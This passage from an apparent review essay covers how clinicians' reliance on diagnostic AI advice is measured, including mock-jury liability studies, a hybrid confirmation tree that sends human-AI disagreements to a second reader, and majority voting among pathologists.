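Readers may also disagree with AI much less often in the clinic than in experiments. According to *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, radiologists disagree with each other on only 1–3% of chest X-rays when the mix of cases resembles daily practice. In the imaging experiments that recorded a first answer, readers disagreed with the AI on about 25% to 38% of cases. If a hospital's radiologists disagreed with its AI on 2% of X-rays, even a switch fraction of 50% would change only one report in 100. An AI that raised many false alarms would disagree with the radiologists far more often.

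The effect of clinical history should depend on what it contains. A recent fall makes a flagged bleed more plausible, while an old scan showing the same bright spot makes it less plausible. Agarwal and colleagues' experiment showed that history made radiologists slightly more accurate, but it did not show whether history made them more or less willing to follow the AI.

There is some direct evidence on time pressure. Rosbach and colleagues' pathology experts gave the AI's estimate more weight when they had a ten-second countdown. A busy clinic may not have the same effect, because the advice doesn't always arrive in time. Seven radiologists in the survey commented that the AI's output was sometimes late or unavailable when they dictated their report. To act on a late flag, they would have to reopen finished work, which the veterinary radiologists in Fogliato and colleagues' two-step group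 rarely did.

Repeated use is the hardest condition to reproduce, since most of these experiments lasted only one or two sessions. In the survey, 20 of the 65 radiologists said that frequent false alarms made them second-guess their own decisions, and 22 said that the time spent on false alarms outweighed the AI's benefits. It is unclear whether these radiologists end up switching more or less often.

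Long use of AI may also change people's first answers. *Beyond AI advice* cites a 2025 study of endoscopists in raising the concern that people who work with AI may lose some of their own skill. They would then make more mistakes unaided, so there would be more disagreements in which the AI is right. A switch fraction measured before the hospital introduced the system would no longer describe how often they switch.

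### Blame for overruling the AI

Participants in a reader study can reject the AI's advice without any risk of being sued. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports on mock-jury research led by Michael Bernstein, who also led the chest X-ray experiment with invented AI errors. *NEJM AI* published the main mock-jury study in June 2025.

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) explains the method. More than 1,300 members of the public read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or an abnormality in the chest, and decided whether the radiologist was liable. The researchers varied what participants learned about the AI. These are the results for the brain bleed:

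| What the mock jurors read | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed the bleed, and jurors learned how often its negative results are wrong | 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | 73% |

In the chest case, which involved a missed lung cancer, 79% of jurors sided with the patient when the AI had found the cancer. Jurors who knew the AI's error rate were more lenient towards radiologists who had contradicted it.

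In every scenario, the radiologist had missed something and the patient had been harmed. The study therefore shows the legal risk of rejecting a correct flag, but not of accepting a false one. A radiologist deciding whether to follow a flag doesn't know whether it is correct.

*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) included cases in which doctors followed the AI and harmed the patient, although the advice was about a chemotherapy dose, not an image. The analysis covered 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. Each participant read one version of the case, in which the AI recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice. Participants then rated on a seven-point scale how reasonable the doctor's decision was.

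When the AI recommended the standard dose, all three groups rated accepting the advice as more reasonable than rejecting it. The US adults' average ratings were 5.45 for accepting and 4.74 for rejecting, and the German physicians' were 6.03 and 5.31. When the AI recommended an unusual dose, accepting and rejecting the advice received similar ratings. The German physicians' ratings matter because German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint, while lay jurors decide such cases in the United States.

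Both experiments give doctors a legal reason to accept some AI advice and no legal reason to reject it. Some radiologists already seem to feel this pressure, since 21 of the 65 surveyed felt legally vulnerable if they overrode the AI. *Radiologist burnout* adds that some institutions keep the AI's findings permanently with the images, where a patient's lawyer could presumably find them.

Legal exposure should therefore make radiologists quicker to switch from "normal" to "abnormal", but probably not from "abnormal" to "normal", because the lawsuits they fear most are about missed disease. This prediction is based on mock jurors' verdicts, and neither experiment measured whether radiologists change their diagnoses for legal reasons.

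Some of the effect would not appear in the switch fraction. Bernstein worries about defensive medicine, in which doctors order extra scans to protect themselves. A radiologist who keeps her answer of "normal" but requests a follow-up scan because of the AI's advice has not switched, even though the patient's care has changed. Researchers who want their results to apply to clinics should record follow-up decisions as well as diagnoses.

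### Sending disagreements to a second person

The first answer is also useful in practice because the AI's advice on that image has not influenced it. *Beyond AI advice* uses this independent answer in a procedure called the hybrid confirmation tree. A dermatologist and an AI classify the same mole independently. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second dermatologist classifies the mole, also without AI advice, and that answer decides the case.

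The dermatologists in this procedure only have to judge the mole, and nobody has to judge whether the AI's advice is right, which people do poorly.

The researchers tested the tree by simulation. They took people's unaided answers from the ten datasets, formed every possible pair of readers, and worked out what the tree would have decided. On average, the tree was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than people who received AI advice in the ordinary way, with a 95% interval from 3.7 to 5.3.

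The paper's main text reports that the tree needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, but the lowest figure in a supplementary table is 20%. In the four medical datasets, both the gains and the need for a second person were mostly below average.

| Dataset | Gain over ordinary advice (points) | 95% interval | Cases that needed a second person | Extra readings per additional correct answer |
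|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chanda and colleagues, skin lesions | 3.3 | 1.0 to 5.7 | 33% | 10 |
| Vodrahalli and colleagues, skin lesions | 4.7 | −3.3 to 12.1 | 35% | 7 |
| Reverberi and colleagues, expert endoscopists | 2.2 | 0.9 to 3.5 | 20% | 9 |
| Reverberi and colleagues, non-expert endoscopists | 1.1 | −0.1 to 2.5 | 25% | 22 |

The last column divides the share of cases that needed a second person by the gain. Ten extra readings to correct one melanoma diagnosis may be worthwhile. But two of the four intervals include zero, so the true number of extra readings per corrected diagnosis could be much higher.

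The tree was 11.9 points less accurate than ordinary advice when the AI was wrong, and 10.4 points more accurate when the AI was right. Images that mislead an AI tend to mislead the second person in the tree too. That person sided with the first reader against a wrong AI only 47% of the time, while readers who received wrong advice rejected it 80% of the time.

The tree did better overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases. If the two differences stayed the same, ordinary advice would be better once the AI's accuracy fell below about 53%. Few hospitals would buy a system with accuracy that low, but a good system's accuracy could fall that far on images from a new scanner or on an unusual type of lesion.

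The second person may add less than the 4.45 points suggest. Of the 34 disagreements in every 100 pooled cases, the tree leads to the correct decision in about 21, the same number as always siding with the AI. People given ordinary advice decide about 17 or 18 correctly. On average, then, the tree's advantage is that readers reject fewer corrections while a person still makes the final decision. This varies between tasks, and where people with advice were already more accurate than the AI, the tree was more accurate than both.

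The tree's benefit depended heavily on how accurate the second person was. If the second person was among the most accurate third of readers, the tree beat ordinary advice by 17 points for the weakest first readers and 5.6 points for the strongest. If the second person was among the least accurate third, ordinary advice was better by 1 to 3 points. A hospital would do best to have junior doctors read first and bring in senior doctors only for disagreements.

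Real readers might not behave like the simulated ones. The second readers in the simulation did not know that anyone had disagreed. In a hospital, they would know that the AI and a colleague had disagreed, and might look longer or report disease more readily. First readers might also take less care if they expected someone else to catch their mistakes.

*Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* tested a similar arrangement on photographs of the back of the eye. An AI and a person each gave an answer, and disagreements went to arbitration. This greatly reduced human reading compared with having two people read every photograph, and diagnostic performance was comparable in some settings. The tree is therefore attractive in programmes that already use two readers, but it adds work where one reader works with AI advice, as in most of the experiments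 described above.

A second opinion might also protect the hospital in court. Bettelheim reports that double-checking AI results could reduce doctors' malpractice risk, according to further research by Bernstein's group, but questions whether doctors can find the time.

### Voting among pathologists

Another option is to let several readers see the AI's advice and take a majority vote. Gu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Majority Voting of Doctors Improves Appropriateness of AI Reliance in Pathology*, tested this with 32 pathology professionals from ten US medical centres, ranging from medical students to specialists. The participants looked for mitoses (dividing cells) in 48 images of brain tumours, first unaided and then, at least three months later, with an AI that drew boxes around suspected mitoses.

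The researchers then formed random groups from the stored answers. A cell counted as a mitosis if more than half of the group had marked it. To calculate RAIR and RSR for a group, they used the majority's unaided answer as the first answer.

| | One pathologist with AI | Three pathologists with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 78% | 85% | – |
| RSR | 74% | 96% | – |
| Share of marked cells that were mitoses | 82% | 90% | 96% |
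| Share of mitoses found | 82% | 84% | 84% |

The large rise in RSR came from the majority vote, and no individual pathologist became better at judging advice. When the AI marked a harmless cell, some pathologists accepted the mark, but usually fewer than half did, so the vote removed it.

The improvement in diagnoses is less certain. The rise from 82% to 90% was statistically significant with groups of five or more, but not with groups of three. The share of mitoses found did not improve significantly with any group size tested, up to nine. Even these tests overstate the significance, because the researchers drew 100 groups of each size from the same few pathologists, and overlapping groups are not independent evidence. Three pathologists with AI were also no better than the AI alone at finding mitoses, and they marked more harmless cells.

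The high RAIR for single pathologists should also be read with caution. After the unaided session, participants received a report of their mistakes and could consult it for two weeks. The researchers flipped and rotated the images for the second session to make them harder to recognise, but participants may still have learned from the report, which could explain some of the corrections credited to the AI.

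The study is closer to clinical work in one respect, because participants could turn the AI off. Three of the 32 hardly used it. Of the other 29, eight kept it off for most of the session and turned it on briefly for each image, creating something like a two-stage design. Fourteen never opened the AI's explanations. Experiments that force everyone to see the advice may therefore overstate how much it would influence clinicians who can choose whether to see it.

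A vote of three triples the reading time compared with ordinary advice, from 23 minutes to about 70 for these 48 images. The tree adds only 20% to 35% more readings in the medical datasets, so it is the faster way to use an AI that is usually right but whose corrections readers tend to reject. Voting seems better suited to an AI with frequent false alarms, because the AI has no vote and a false alarm has to mislead most of the group to change the result. The two studies used different tasks, so their results can't show which method is more accurate. A hospital could reduce the reading time for voting without changing any result by asking a third pathologist only about the cells on which the first two disagree.
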